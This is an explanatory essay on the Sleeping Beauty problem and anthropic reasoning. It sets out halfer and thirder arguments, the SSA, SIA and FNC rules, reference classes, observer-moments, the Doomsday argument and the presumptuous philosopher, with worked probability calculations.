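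Imaging can be the right rule when we learn that a situation has changed, while conditioning suits news about a stable situation. Suppose a basket holds an apple and a banana, only an apple, or only a banana, each with probability 1/3. If someone looks inside and reports that there is no banana, the basket must hold only an apple, as conditioning implies. If someone instead reports having removed any banana that was there, the basket now holds an apple with probability 2/3 and nothing with probability 1/3, as imaging implies.

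Cozic thinks Beauty learns of a change when she is told "it is Monday", because it is no longer Sunday. But he acknowledges that the date changed before she woke, and that nothing changes between her waking and her learning the day. He admits that if she is only refining her beliefs when she learns the day, his case for double halving fails. To defend it, he imagines someone who removes any banana and any coconut from a basket, then reports the missing banana first and the missing coconut later. Imaging is the better rule for both reports, even though the basket doesn't change between them.

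This example differs from Beauty's because the report about the coconut would be true whatever the basket had held, whereas "it is Monday" would be false if Beauty were in T2. Hearing that it is Monday therefore rules out T2, so it seems more like a report from someone who has looked in the basket. Zhang also rejects imaging here, because the question is about the coin, which does not change when the date does.

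### Wakings that might fail

White (2006), in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, gives halfers another argument, which does not depend on what Beauty should think on Monday. He replaces each scheduled waking with a device that wakes Beauty with chance c. The experimenters switch it on once after heads and twice after tails. This is the original problem when c is 1. If c is less than 1, she might sleep through the whole experiment, so even halfers agree that waking is evidence for tails.

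The chance that she wakes at least once is c after heads. After tails it is 1 − (1 − c)², which equals 2c − c². Conditioning on having woken at least once gives:

P(heads | woken at least once) = (c/2) / (c/2 + (2c − c²)/2) = 1/(3 − c)

This is 1/2 when c is 1, 0.4 when c is 1/2, and about 0.345 when c is 1/10, and it approaches 1/3 as c shrinks toward zero. Elga's argument gives 1/3 for every value of c because the device doesn't affect its premises. The two tails wakings are still equally likely, and on Monday heads and tails still look equally likely.

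White thinks this cannot be right. The smaller c is, the more a second attempt improves Beauty's chance of waking, so her credence should depend on c. In his example, c is 1/10, and if the coin lands tails, the experimenters switch on the device on 25 different days. Her chance of waking at least once is then 10% after heads and about 93% after tails. Yet the thirder gives heads a credence of 1/26, the same as if all 25 wakings were certain. White concludes that the thirder's arguments must contain a mistake, although he does not claim to have found it.

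Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, answers that Beauty learns that the experimenters woke her today, not merely that they woke her at least once. Horgan has her set aside the fact that she is awake and assign a probability of 1/4 to each combination of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. The probability that a combination holds and that she wakes today is then zero for heads and Tuesday and c/4 for each of the other three, where c is the probability that she wakes today given that combination. Dividing the c/4 for heads and Monday by the total of 3c/4 gives heads a probability of 1/3, and c cancels out.

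This is a good reply for thirders who think that waking gives Beauty new evidence. For thirders who deny that it does, including Elga, Horgan concedes that White's case is a real difficulty. The reply also requires Beauty to give some initial credence to the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday, when she would be asleep and unable to consider anything. Pust has objected to that step.

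White's formula causes trouble for halfers too. In *A challenge for halfers*, the philosopher Cian Dorr puts a skylight in Beauty's room, so the weather has the same effect as the fly or the coloured paper. Each day's weather is equally likely to be any of n kinds, independently of the coin and of the other day's weather. A halfer who sees snow and conditions on "Beauty is awake on a snowy day at least once" uses White's calculation with c equal to 1/n. Seeing any other weather would lower her credence in heads by the same amount, so it seems irrational for her to wait until she looks before lowering it.

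### Two coins that match or differ

Conitzer's counterexample targets the rule behind this calculation, which Briggs named the Halfer Rule. Under this rule, Beauty gives zero credence to the possible worlds her evidence rules out and rescales her credences in the rest, keeping their ratios the same. The number of wakings in a world makes no difference. In the original problem, her credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she wakes and when she learns that it is Monday, because neither fact rules out heads or tails.

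In Conitzer's version, the experimenters toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both days however they land. On Monday they show her the first coin and on Tuesday the second. The coins look the same, and she still forgets Monday.

| Coins | Probability | Beauty sees on Monday | Beauty sees on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | Heads | Heads |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | Heads | Tails |
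| Tails, heads | 1/4 | Tails | Heads |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 | Tails | Tails |

On Sunday, Beauty's credence that the two coins match is 1/2, and seeing one fair coin shouldn't change it. But if she sees heads, the Halfer Rule eliminates only the world with two tails. The other three worlds get 1/3 each, and the coins match in just one of them, so her credence in a match drops to 1/3. It also drops to 1/3 if she sees tails.

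Suppose an experimenter then tells her what day it is. If she has seen heads, two worlds remain whether it is Monday or Tuesday, and her credence in a match goes back to 1/2. So while her credence is 1/3, she knows that it will soon be 1/2 whatever the experimenter says, with no sleep or memory loss in between. Thirders avoid this problem by counting the wakings at which she sees heads. Two of the four are in the world with two heads, so her credence in a match stays at 1/2 throughout.

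The example refutes only halfers who use the Halfer Rule, mainly double halfers. Bostrom's hybrid model seems to share the problem if each world keeps its Sunday probability and divides it among the wakings at which Beauty sees heads. Lewis's view avoids the problem because, if each of the four worlds divides its probability equally between its two wakings before she looks, every waking gets 1/8, and the probability of a match is still 1/2 after she sees heads.

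Conitzer describes a similar response, in which a halfer treats her present waking as a random draw from the wakings that actually happen. But if the experimenters wake Beauty only on days when that day's coin landed heads, the probability that the coins match becomes 1/3, even though her experience on a heads day is the same as before. A halfer who reasons this way must say that her credence depends on whether she would have woken on days she could easily tell apart from this one. Conitzer also notes that this approach leads to a result of John Pittard's in which two people with the same information should disagree.

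### Should Beauty follow her evidence?

Lewis's followers survive the two coins, but Ackermans has another argument against them. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings before the experimenters would wake her. She dreams whether the coin lands heads or tails, so by Lewis's own principle her credence in heads during the dream is 1/2. She cannot yet rule out heads and Tuesday, so her credence in heads and Monday must be less than 1/2. Call it x. When the experimenters wake her, she can rule out heads and Tuesday, and conditioning gives:

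P(heads) = x / (x + 1/2)

This is below 1/2 whenever x is below 1/2. If Monday and Tuesday are equally likely during the dream, x is 1/4 and the answer is 1/3. Lewis's followers already condition on "it is Monday", so they can't easily refuse to condition on "they woke me today". They can reply that the original Beauty doesn't dream, but they need to explain why an uneventful dream should change what she believes about the coin.

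*Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz, 2025) defends Lewis's numbers while granting that the evidence supports 1/3. Schwarz accepts Horgan's reasoning that the set-up supports all four combinations equally and that being awake excludes one of them. But he denies that people should always proportion their beliefs to their present evidence. He holds that beliefs should also develop properly from earlier ones, and he asks which credences Beauty should plan on Sunday to have when she wakes if she wants them to be as accurate as possible.

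If she considers only her next waking, which is certain to be on Monday, she should plan to wake up with a credence of 1/2 in heads and certain that it is Monday. But after tails she would wake on Tuesday with the same beliefs and be badly wrong about the day. Schwarz concludes that both tails wakings must count. One way to score a credence x in heads is to charge a penalty of (1 − x)² if the coin lands heads and x² if it lands tails. If she averages the penalties of the two tails wakings, her expected penalty is:

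1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x²

This is lowest when x is 1/2. If she adds the two penalties instead, the second term doubles, and the best value of x is 1/3.

Schwarz argues for averaging with the case of Fred. A machine will teleport Fred to one moon if a coin lands heads and copy him to two moons if it lands tails. With adding, Fred would wake up with a credence of 2/3 in tails, although nothing has gone wrong with his memory or reasoning. Someone undecided about a theory on which people constantly split into copies would also grow more and more confident of it without any relevant evidence. With averaging, Fred's credence stays at 1/2. Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes and 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday, as Lewis said.

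On this account, thirders ask what Beauty's evidence supports when she wakes, while halfers ask how her Sunday beliefs should change. That would plausibly explain why the dispute has lasted so long, but Ackermans shows that Schwarz's rule is sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. Schwarz assumes that the experimenters erase Beauty's memory of Monday only after tails. In Lewis's description they always erase it, so after heads she would wake on Wednesday and again update directly from her Sunday beliefs. The rule then averages Monday with Wednesday, which halves the weight of the heads waking on Monday and makes the best credence in heads 1/3. In Elga's description, where the drug erases every waking, the best credence is 3/7.

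In a more extreme case, tails leads to a million wakings, but the experimenters immediately tell Beauty the day on all except Monday and Tuesday. Schwarz's rule then gives heads a probability of about 0.999998 on Monday, because it spreads the weight of tails equally over all million wakings, and Beauty is unsure of the day on only two of them. Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty cannot tell apart, which restores 1/2 in all these versions. But Ackermans doubts that there is a good reason to average at all. On Sunday, each tails waking is as likely to occur as the heads waking, and counting each one fully gives 1/3 again.

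### One world or many

Zhang's March 2026 defence of halving draws on quantum mechanics. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. The Born rule, the standard formula for quantum probabilities, gives each branch a weight. The experimenters could use a quantum coin with two equally weighted outcomes, so that Beauty wakes once in the heads branch and twice in the tails branch.

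Peter Lewis (not David Lewis) argued in 2007 that many-worlds theorists should answer 1/2. Suppose that after tails the experimenters toss a second quantum coin and wake Beauty only on the day it selects. Both tails wakings still happen, but in separate branches, and Beauty's uncertainty seems the same as before. The weights are then 1/2 for the heads waking and 1/4 for each tails waking. Peter Lewis favoured 1/3 for an ordinary coin, and he thought this mismatch might count against many worlds. Zhang accepts his argument about the quantum coin but removes the mismatch by answering 1/2 in both cases.

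Na'ama Hallakoun, Berry Groisman and Lev Vaidman had instead derived 1/3 for the quantum coin. They gave equal weight to the four combinations of outcome and day, removed the heads-Tuesday combination, and rescaled the other three to 1/3 each. Zhang objects that the weights belong to branches and already add to 1. Zhang argues that the coin splits the world only once, so the heads branch has probability 1/2, and the extra waking in the tails branch is no reason to rescale it.

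Zhang's objection identifies the disputed step but doesn't settle the dispute. The Born rule gives the heads branch a probability of 1/2, the same probability heads had on Sunday with the fair coin. But the rule doesn't determine how Beauty should divide her credence among wakings when one branch contains two of them. A thirder who thinks being awake now is evidence for tails can say the same about the quantum coin.

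## How do the two answers become rules for counting observers and observing time?

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the coin determines how often one woman wakes, but in questions about evolution or AI, the number of observers usually varies instead. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) describes a variant called the incubator, in which there is no Beauty on Sunday. The experiment creates one person if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, each in an identical room. A person in one of these rooms has no earlier credence to keep or revise, so she needs a rule for what to conclude from her existence.

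Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives a more everyday example, the Sailor's Child. A sailor visits two ports, and a woman in each wants to have a child with him. He tosses a coin. He has a child with each woman if it lands tails, and if it lands heads he has one child, with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child and know all this, but neither you nor your mother has seen the guidebook. Your mother can reason that she was certain to have a child after tails and had an even chance after heads, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. Neal thinks you should agree with her, since you have the same information. If you later learn that your port comes first, your credence in heads should return to 1/2, as a thirder's does when Beauty learns that it is Monday.

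A halfer can still object that if your mother had no child, she would have been there to notice, but you would not. *God's Coin Toss*, an example from Shulman and Bostrom, has no one in the mother's position. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You are one of these people, and you know how the experiment works. Before you see your room number, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads? How confident should you be once you see that your number is ten or lower?

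### Two rules

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, which is a set of observers such as all humans or all intelligent beings. In God's Coin Toss, we can assume the reference class contains everyone in the rooms.

Before you see your number, everyone in the class is in the same position as you, whichever way the coin landed. The likelihood of your evidence is 1 under both hypotheses, and heads stays at 1/2. Once you know that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the likelihoods differ. After heads everyone is in those rooms, but after tails only ten people in a thousand are. Bayes' rule gives:

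P(heads | first ten rooms) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they imply. Bostrom originally used the name for an optional addition to SSA. Armstrong notes that most people now use "SIA" for the two combined and "SSA" for self-sampling alone.

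Shulman and Bostrom write SIA as an algorithm. It takes the probability that each hypothesis would have if you ignored your own existence and multiplies it by the number of observers under that hypothesis whose situation you could not tell apart from your own. It then divides each result by the total across all hypotheses so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| Step | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
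| Prior | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Observers in your situation | 10 | 1,000 |
| Prior × observers | 5 | 500 |
| Divided by the total, 505 | 1/101 | 100/101 |

The final step is to split each hypothesis's share equally among its observers. Each of the ten rooms after heads gets 1/1,010, and so does each of the thousand rooms after tails. With a fair coin, SIA therefore treats you as a random draw from everyone who might have existed. Under SSA, you settle how probable each world is before asking who you are in it. When you learn that your room is one of the first ten, SIA gives heads a probability of 1/2, because either hypothesis puts ten observers in your situation.

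If God creates one person when a coin lands heads and two when it lands tails, the same calculations give the same answers as in Sleeping Beauty, with room 1 in place of Monday.

| Rule | 10 or 1,000 people: before | After learning "first ten rooms" | 1 or 2 people: before | After learning "room 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

SSA thus generalises Lewis's position, and SIA generalises the thirder's. The table omits the double halfer's answer, 1/2 both before and after you see your number, but SSA can produce it with a different reference class. Suppose that after you see your number, your class contains only people who have discovered that they are in one of the first ten rooms. All of them share your evidence however the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

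### Who belongs in the reference class?

Under SSA, the answer can also depend on people who have nothing to do with the coin. Suppose that a thousand spectators exist outside the rooms whether the coin lands heads or tails, and that your reference class includes them. Being in a room is now evidence. Ten of 1,010 people are in rooms after heads, and 1,000 of 2,000 are after tails. Before you see your number, your credence in heads is therefore:

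P(heads | in a room) = (10/1,010) / (10/1,010 + 1,000/2,000) = 2/103

This is about 0.02 instead of 1/2, and as the number of spectators grows it approaches 1/101, the answer that SIA gave without them.

In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom finds the same pattern in Beauty's case. If her reference class contains only wakings that she can't tell apart, her credence in heads is 1/2. If it also contains her other periods awake, such as Monday afternoon, when she knows the day, her credence is 2/5. This is because, in his version, one of her three periods after heads matches her present evidence, compared with two of four after tails. If the class also includes many observers outside the experiment, her credence approaches 1/3. Bostrom concludes that halfers and thirders can both be right, because the problem as usually stated doesn't determine which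 observers to include.

Neal thinks this flexibility counts against SSA. He gives Beauty a companion, a prince whom the experimenters wake on both days. Like Walleghem's Prince, he lowers his credence in heads to 1/3 when he sees her awake. If each of them uses a reference class containing only their own wakings, Beauty stays at 1/2, so two people with the same information disagree. If the class contains both people's wakings, they agree on 2/5, which neither side of the debate wants and which would change with more companions. If it contains all human wakings, they agree on roughly 1/3. Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, where reasonable people may also differ. Neal replies that a prior expresses a belief about the world and a reference class does not, so the choice of class shouldn't affect anyone's beliefs about facts.

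In *Observation Selection Theory*, the preceding chapter, Bostrom argues that your reference class should not be limited to observers whose situation is indistinguishable from your own. Suppose that two equally probable theories each put people in three rooms. Under the first, two have black beards and one has a white beard. Under the second, the numbers are reversed. If you discover that your beard is black, you should favour the first theory by two to one. But if your reference class contains only people who have made the same discovery, the discovery is certain under both theories and favours neither. The same problem would arise in cosmology. In a large enough universe, someone will get each possible instrument reading by accident, so with such a narrow class no reading could count against a theory of such a universe.

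Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) defend reference classes in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. Their rule, Full Indexical Conditioning, keeps SSA's random draw, and they argue that the choice of class doesn't affect any substantive conclusion as long as the class is large enough for the question. In their example, Alice knows that she was born in Wales but not how many people live in any country. If her class is the people of Wales and the United States, her birthplace is evidence that a large proportion of those people are Welsh. If it is the people of the United Kingdom and North America, her birthplace is evidence about the Welsh proportion of that larger group. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different proportions. But this defence doesn't help in God's Coin Toss, where the coin determines both proportions. Adding the spectators to the class changes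 the credence in the same proposition, heads, from 1/2 to 2/103.

SIA avoids the problem because the size of the class cancels out, as Neal shows. Let C be the number of observers in the class under some hypothesis, and D the number in exactly your situation. SSA multiplies the hypothesis's prior by D/C, the chance that a random member of the class would be in your situation. Adding Bostrom's original self-indication principle multiplies it by C as well:

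prior × C × D/C = prior × D

With the spectators included, heads gets a weight of 1/2 × 1,010 × 10/1,010 = 5, and tails gets 1/2 × 2,000 × 1,000/2,000 = 500. These are the same weights as before, so the probability of heads is again 1/101. The class only has to be broad enough to include everyone who could be in your situation.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal takes the cancellation as a hint that the reference class was never useful. His alternative, Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC), conditions on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere. FNC leaves out self-locating, or "indexical", information and doesn't treat you as a random draw from a reference class.

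Leaving out some of your memories can give you the wrong credences, even if those memories seem irrelevant. In one of Neal's examples, you take part in an experiment with one to twenty participants, each number equally likely. Everyone goes to a separate room and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some participant got that sequence, your credence in each number of participants ranges from 0.009 for one to 0.069 for twenty. But an experiment with twenty participants was twenty times as likely to recruit you as an experiment with one, so the second credence should be twenty times the first.

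Conditioning on everything you know gives the right ratio. You know that some participant got heads, tails, tails and also has your age, hair colour, schooling and opinions. The chance that any given participant fits this description is tiny, so a match is almost exactly twenty times as likely with twenty participants as with one. Your credence then ranges from 0.005 to 0.095.

In general, suppose that each of N observers has a chance ε of having exactly your memories, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is:

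1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

When N × ε is much smaller than 1, the probability of your evidence is very close to N × ε. Doubling the number of observers then doubles that probability, so FNC agrees with SIA. In God's Coin Toss, if ε is one in a million, FNC gives heads a probability of almost exactly 1/101. If you then see that you are in room 7, FNC gives heads 1/2, because there is one room 7 however the coin landed. FNC also makes Beauty a thirder, because her whole experience of a waking has the same effect as the fly that brought her credence in heads close to 1/3.

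FNC and SIA give different answers when duplicates of you become likely. If ε were 1/100, a match would have a probability of about 0.096 after heads and would be practically certain after tails, so FNC would give heads a probability of about 0.087. If everyone God created had exactly the same memories and surroundings, a match would be certain either way, so FNC would leave heads at 1/2, while SIA would still give 1/101. The same happens in a universe so large that someone with your memories is bound to exist under every hypothesis. For this reason, Neal mostly restricts FNC to theories on which the universe may be very large but probably doesn't contain two observers with the same memories.

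FNC avoids the arbitrary choice of a reference class, but its answer to Sleeping Beauty depends on trivial details. It makes Beauty a thirder only because no two of her wakings are exactly alike. If she woke in a featureless room and had exactly the same thoughts each time, she would be a halfer. Neal replies that such perfect repetition is arguably impossible in principle, and that imagining it has confused the debate. Someone who thinks the fly has nothing to do with the coin may still find it odd that Beauty's answer depends on there being such details.

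### What counts as one observation?

SIA gives the thirder's answer only if it counts Beauty's wakings. There is only one Beauty however the coin lands, so counting whole people would give heads a probability of 1/2. *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* therefore defines SIA in terms of "centers", which are slices of people at particular times.

Bostrom calls a short stretch of one observer's experience an observer-moment. In *Observation Selection Theory* he uses this term to define the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, the rule that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. His simplest example is Mr. Amnesiac, the only person who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and he remembers nothing for long. He learns the arrangement from posters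 in both rooms. Two thirds of his observer-moments are in Room 1, so at any point his credence that he is in Room 1 should be 2/3.

Observer-moments can be any length, as long as they are all equally long and short enough to show the proportions. Room 1 has twice as many moments as Room 2 whether Mr. Amnesiac divides his life into hours or seconds. Bostrom gives the same answer if two different people occupy the rooms, one for two hours and the other for one hour, and neither can tell which room they are in.

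Observer-moments also let one person belong to different reference classes at different times. In another of Bostrom's examples, a fair coin produces two people if it lands heads, one with a black beard and one with a white beard, and only a black-bearded person if it lands tails. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. If all these hours belong to one class, the hour in which someone knows his beard is black makes up a quarter of the class after heads and half after tails. Someone who sees that his beard is black should therefore give heads a probability of 1/3. But if that hour has a class of its own, he should stay at 1/2. Bostrom claims only that dividing the hours this way is permissible, not that it is required. This is the idea behind his double-halfer position on Beauty.

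### One hour or three

Mr. Amnesiac is awake for the same three hours whatever happens. Counting time has a larger effect when the coin determines how long the observer is awake. Suppose the experimenters wake Beauty only once, for one hour if the coin lands heads and three hours if it lands tails. She has no clock, and the drug stops her from noticing how long she has been awake, so every moment feels the same.

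If she counts wakings, there is one either way, and both rules give heads 1/2. If she counts hours, there is one hour after heads and three after tails, and SIA gives:

P(heads) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3) = 1/4

When someone tells her that it is the first hour, one hour remains under each hypothesis, and her credence in heads rises to 1/2. Under SSA with all her hours in one class, heads starts at 1/2. The first hour is all of her time awake after heads but only a third of it after tails, so learning that it is the first hour gives:

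P(heads | first hour) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4

These are the answers that SIA and Lewis's view would give if Beauty woke once after heads and three times after tails.

The length of a waking matters only to someone who can't tell how far into it she is. In the usual problem, the experimenters question Beauty just as she wakes. Each waking has one beginning, so a thirder who counts time still answers 1/3 however long the wakings last. If the experimenters instead questioned her at a point unknown to her, and the heads waking lasted twice as long as each tails waking, a thirder who counted hours would give heads a probability of 1/2.

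A thirder has a good reason to count hours in the three-hour case. Suppose that after tails the experimenters erase Beauty's memory at the end of each hour. She then has three short wakings instead of one long one, and a thirder's credence in heads should be 1/4. But for the original example to work, Beauty must already remember so little that she can't tell the first hour from the third. Erasing the little she still remembers doesn't seem like a reason to change her credence from 1/2 to 1/4.

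The calculation in *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* uses the proportion of the experiment that Beauty spends awake. That proportion is now three times as large after tails, so the calculation also leads to 1/4. Horgan's argument for 1/3 in the original problem leads to 1/2 here, because the experimenters were certain to wake Beauty on the one day in question. The two arguments agree about the original problem but disagree about this one because the first uses "I am awake at this moment" as evidence and the second uses "they woke me today".

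Bostrom's betting argument doesn't settle the matter. To support his answer about the two people in different rooms, he supposes that every five minutes they each bet on which room they are in. At odds that match a credence of 2/3 in Room 1, they break even as a pair. But this schedule produces twice as many bets in Room 1 as in the other room. If each person bet only once, they would break even as a pair at odds that match a credence of 1/2.

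### Minds that run at different speeds

Humans usually have about the same amount of experience in each hour of clock time, but software could have more or less. Bostrom imagines two similar minds running on two computers, one with a faster clock rate, and suggests that the faster computer produces more observer-moments per second. He proposes dividing observers into segments of equal subjective time, by which he means the amount of thought and experience that takes place, not how long an interval seems to last. He calls the proposal plausible and says nothing else in his discussion depends on it.

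Counting subjective time instead of clock time can greatly change an observer's credence. Suppose a computer runs a conscious program for an hour, at normal speed if a coin lands heads and a thousand times faster if it lands tails. The program can't see a clock or tell how far it has got. Under SIA, its credence in heads is 1/2 if it counts clock time. If it counts subjective time, there are a thousand times as many observer-moments after tails, so its credence in heads is 1/1,001.

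The arguments for counting hours give different answers in this case. A visitor who looked in at a random time would be as likely to find the program running after heads as after tails, so the calculation based on time spent awake gives 1/2. Erasing the program's memory after each hour's worth of experience would produce one waking after heads and a thousand after tails, which favours 1/1,001. FNC also favours the faster run, provided the program's experiences keep changing and it remembers little of the earlier ones. A thousand times as much experience then gives its exact present state of mind about a thousand times as many chances to occur.

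Subjective time is also difficult to measure. *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* discusses one proposed measure for animals, the fastest flicker they can see. Some birds and insects can see flickering that is too fast for humans, which might mean that they experience more in each second, or only that they have quicker eyes. Even if subjective time were easy to measure, it might not be the right thing to count. Bostrom asks whether individual thoughts would be a more basic unit and whether clearer or more intense moments should count for more, but he leaves both questions open.

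Most of the work on felt duration concerns ethics rather than credence. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, asks whether the badness of a pain depends on its objective duration, its subjective duration, both or neither. An answer would help us decide how much a fast mind's suffering matters, but not how likely anyone is to be that mind. Someone could consistently believe that a mind running a thousand times faster suffers a thousand times as much in an hour and still give heads a credence of 1/2.

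## What does each rule force you to believe?

SSA and SIA both lead to extreme conclusions when populations are large. Under SSA, someone who knows roughly where she comes in human history should become much more confident that humanity will end soon. Under SIA, someone who doesn't know where she is in the universe should be almost certain that it has a vast population. Supporters of each rule treat the other rule's conclusion as a reason to reject that rule.

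### The Doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised the Doomsday argument in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie later developed it in print. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* introduces it with two urns. One holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000, but you don't know which is which. You draw ball number 7 from the left urn. That draw was 100,000 times as likely from the ten-ball urn, so you should be about 99.999% sure that the left urn is the one with ten balls.

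The Doomsday argument treats your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, like the number on the ball. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, compares two hypotheses, one on which about 200 billion humans will ever live and one on which 200 trillion will. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, you are equally likely to have any rank. The probability of your actual rank is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second, so it favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000. Suppose that the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and so on had led you to give the smaller total a probability of 10%. Bayes' rule then gives:

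P(200 billion | your rank) = (0.1 × 1,000) / (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.99

Your credence in an early end has risen from 10% to 99%, although you have learned nothing new about weapons or diseases. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, shows that the argument works even if you don't know your birth rank. Carlsmith explains that it depends on how many members of the reference class are in a different situation from yours.

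SIA removes the effect completely. Before you consider your rank, it favours the larger total by a factor of 1,000, because that total includes 1,000 times as many people you could be. Your rank then favours the smaller total by the same factor.

| Stage | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 90% |
| After SIA's weighting | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| After learning your rank | 10% | 90% |

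Ćirković, who rejects SIA, accepts that the cancellation is exact. Lacki (2021) objects in *The Noonday Argument* that nobody starts out thinking a future spread across the galaxy is 10²⁰ times as likely as extinction this century, then returns to even odds on learning today's date. But SIA doesn't require these two steps. Carlsmith prefers to count only the people in exactly your situation, including what you know about your birth rank. Both hypotheses contain the same number of these people, so the prior doesn't change.

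*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that only SIA avoids treating an early rank as evidence for a smaller total. Suppose someone doesn't yet know her rank and, rejecting SIA, gives no extra credence to the larger total. If she learns that she came late, she will be certain of the larger total. If learning that she came early left her credences unchanged, her confidence in the larger total could rise but never fall, so it should have been higher already. Learning that she came early must therefore make her more confident of the smaller total.

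This argument works against anyone who updates by conditioning, but double halfers already reject conditioning when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, also maintain that one can reject both SIA and the Doomsday argument. *Against Self-Location* (2024) rejects the Doomsday argument's starting point. If no physical process assigned you to one birth rank out of many, rationality permits but doesn't require you to think that you are probably a typical human. On this view, two people with the same evidence could disagree completely about humanity's future and both be rational.

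### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is set in the year 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, which their evidence supports equally. On the first theory, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the second it contains a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of the theories. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times as likely to be true:

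P(second theory) = 10¹² / (10¹² + 1)

Carlsmith's version of the case makes the philosopher look even worse. Suppose the physicists run an experiment anyway, and the result favours the first theory by a thousand to one. The philosopher still favours the second by a billion to one, so she bets her savings on the next experiment and loses. The evidence now favours the first theory by a million to one, but she still favours the second by a million to one and mortgages her house to bet again.

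Ćirković discusses a crank who believes that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies of itself on "other planes". SIA would make this theory almost certain unless its prior probability were smaller than one in 10^(10^100). Scientists all dismiss the theory, but the chance that they are all wrong is surely greater than that. Ćirković thinks that avoiding the Doomsday argument does not justify accepting this consequence.

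Carlsmith agrees that this is a problem and compares it to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises a reward so large that it seems worth handing over your wallet however unlikely he is to pay. Few people give up the idea that larger benefits are worth more because of that puzzle, and Carlsmith thinks we shouldn't be quick to give up SIA either. The comparison shows that huge numbers cause trouble for other principles too, but it doesn't make the crank's theory any more believable.

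Ćirković also argues that SIA fits badly with what we know about the universe. Other things being equal, SIA favours a planetary system with 10⁹⁹ inhabitants over one with 10⁹, but thinking uses energy, so a region of space can support only so many observers. A supporter of SIA can reply that other things are not equal, since the larger number already has a prior close to zero given what we know of physics. The empty sky is harder for SIA's supporters to explain. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out that SIA favours a crowded universe, although we see no sign of anyone else. Supporters therefore need something that limits the number of observers, such as the destructive "infections" that the paper models. The conflict is less severe if we follow Carlsmith and count only observers in our situation. We see an empty sky, so SIA does not favour a theory for containing observers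 who can see their neighbours.

### Infinitely many observers

SIA's preference for large populations has no upper limit. Suppose that you are almost sure the universe contains a trillion observers in your situation, but you give a probability of one in a million to a theory on which it contains N of them. SIA gives that theory a credence of:

(10⁻⁶ × N) / (10⁻⁶ × N + (1 − 10⁻⁶) × 10¹²)

If N is 10²⁴, this is about 0.999999, and it approaches 1 as N grows. If the theory implies infinitely many such observers, you should be certain of it given any prior above zero. Carlsmith thinks the best version of SIA probably has this consequence. He regards this certainty as overconfident, because cosmologists have not ruled out a finite universe.

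*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* accepts the result and argues further that SIA supports theories on which every possible person exists. One such theory is David Lewis's modal realism, which holds that all possible worlds are as real as ours. Lewis proposed it for other reasons, so SIA's supporters did not have to invent a theory to fit their rule. But most philosophers would find it strange to become certain of such a theory merely by noticing that they exist.

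SIA also has trouble comparing infinite universes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, God creates an infinite line of people. If a fair coin lands heads, one person in every million gets a red jacket and the rest get blue. If it lands tails, everyone gets red. Your jacket is red, which seems like strong evidence for tails. But there are infinitely many red jackets either way, so SIA multiplies both priors by infinity and gives no answer. SSA has the same problem, because it has to divide one infinite number by another.

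One solution is to measure the proportion of red jackets in a larger and larger region and see what value it approaches. But rearranging the same people can change that value. Ćirković would instead compare the number of observers in a fixed volume of space, which at least allows finite and infinite universes to be compared. SSA can also produce certainty, but in favor of a finite population. Once you know that you belong to some finite group, that group is an infinitely small part of any infinite population, so SSA rules out an infinite population.

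### Is SSA any less presumptuous?

Carlsmith agrees that the philosopher's confidence counts against SIA. He thinks we should consider accepting SIA anyway, because SSA leads to conclusions that are at least as bad.

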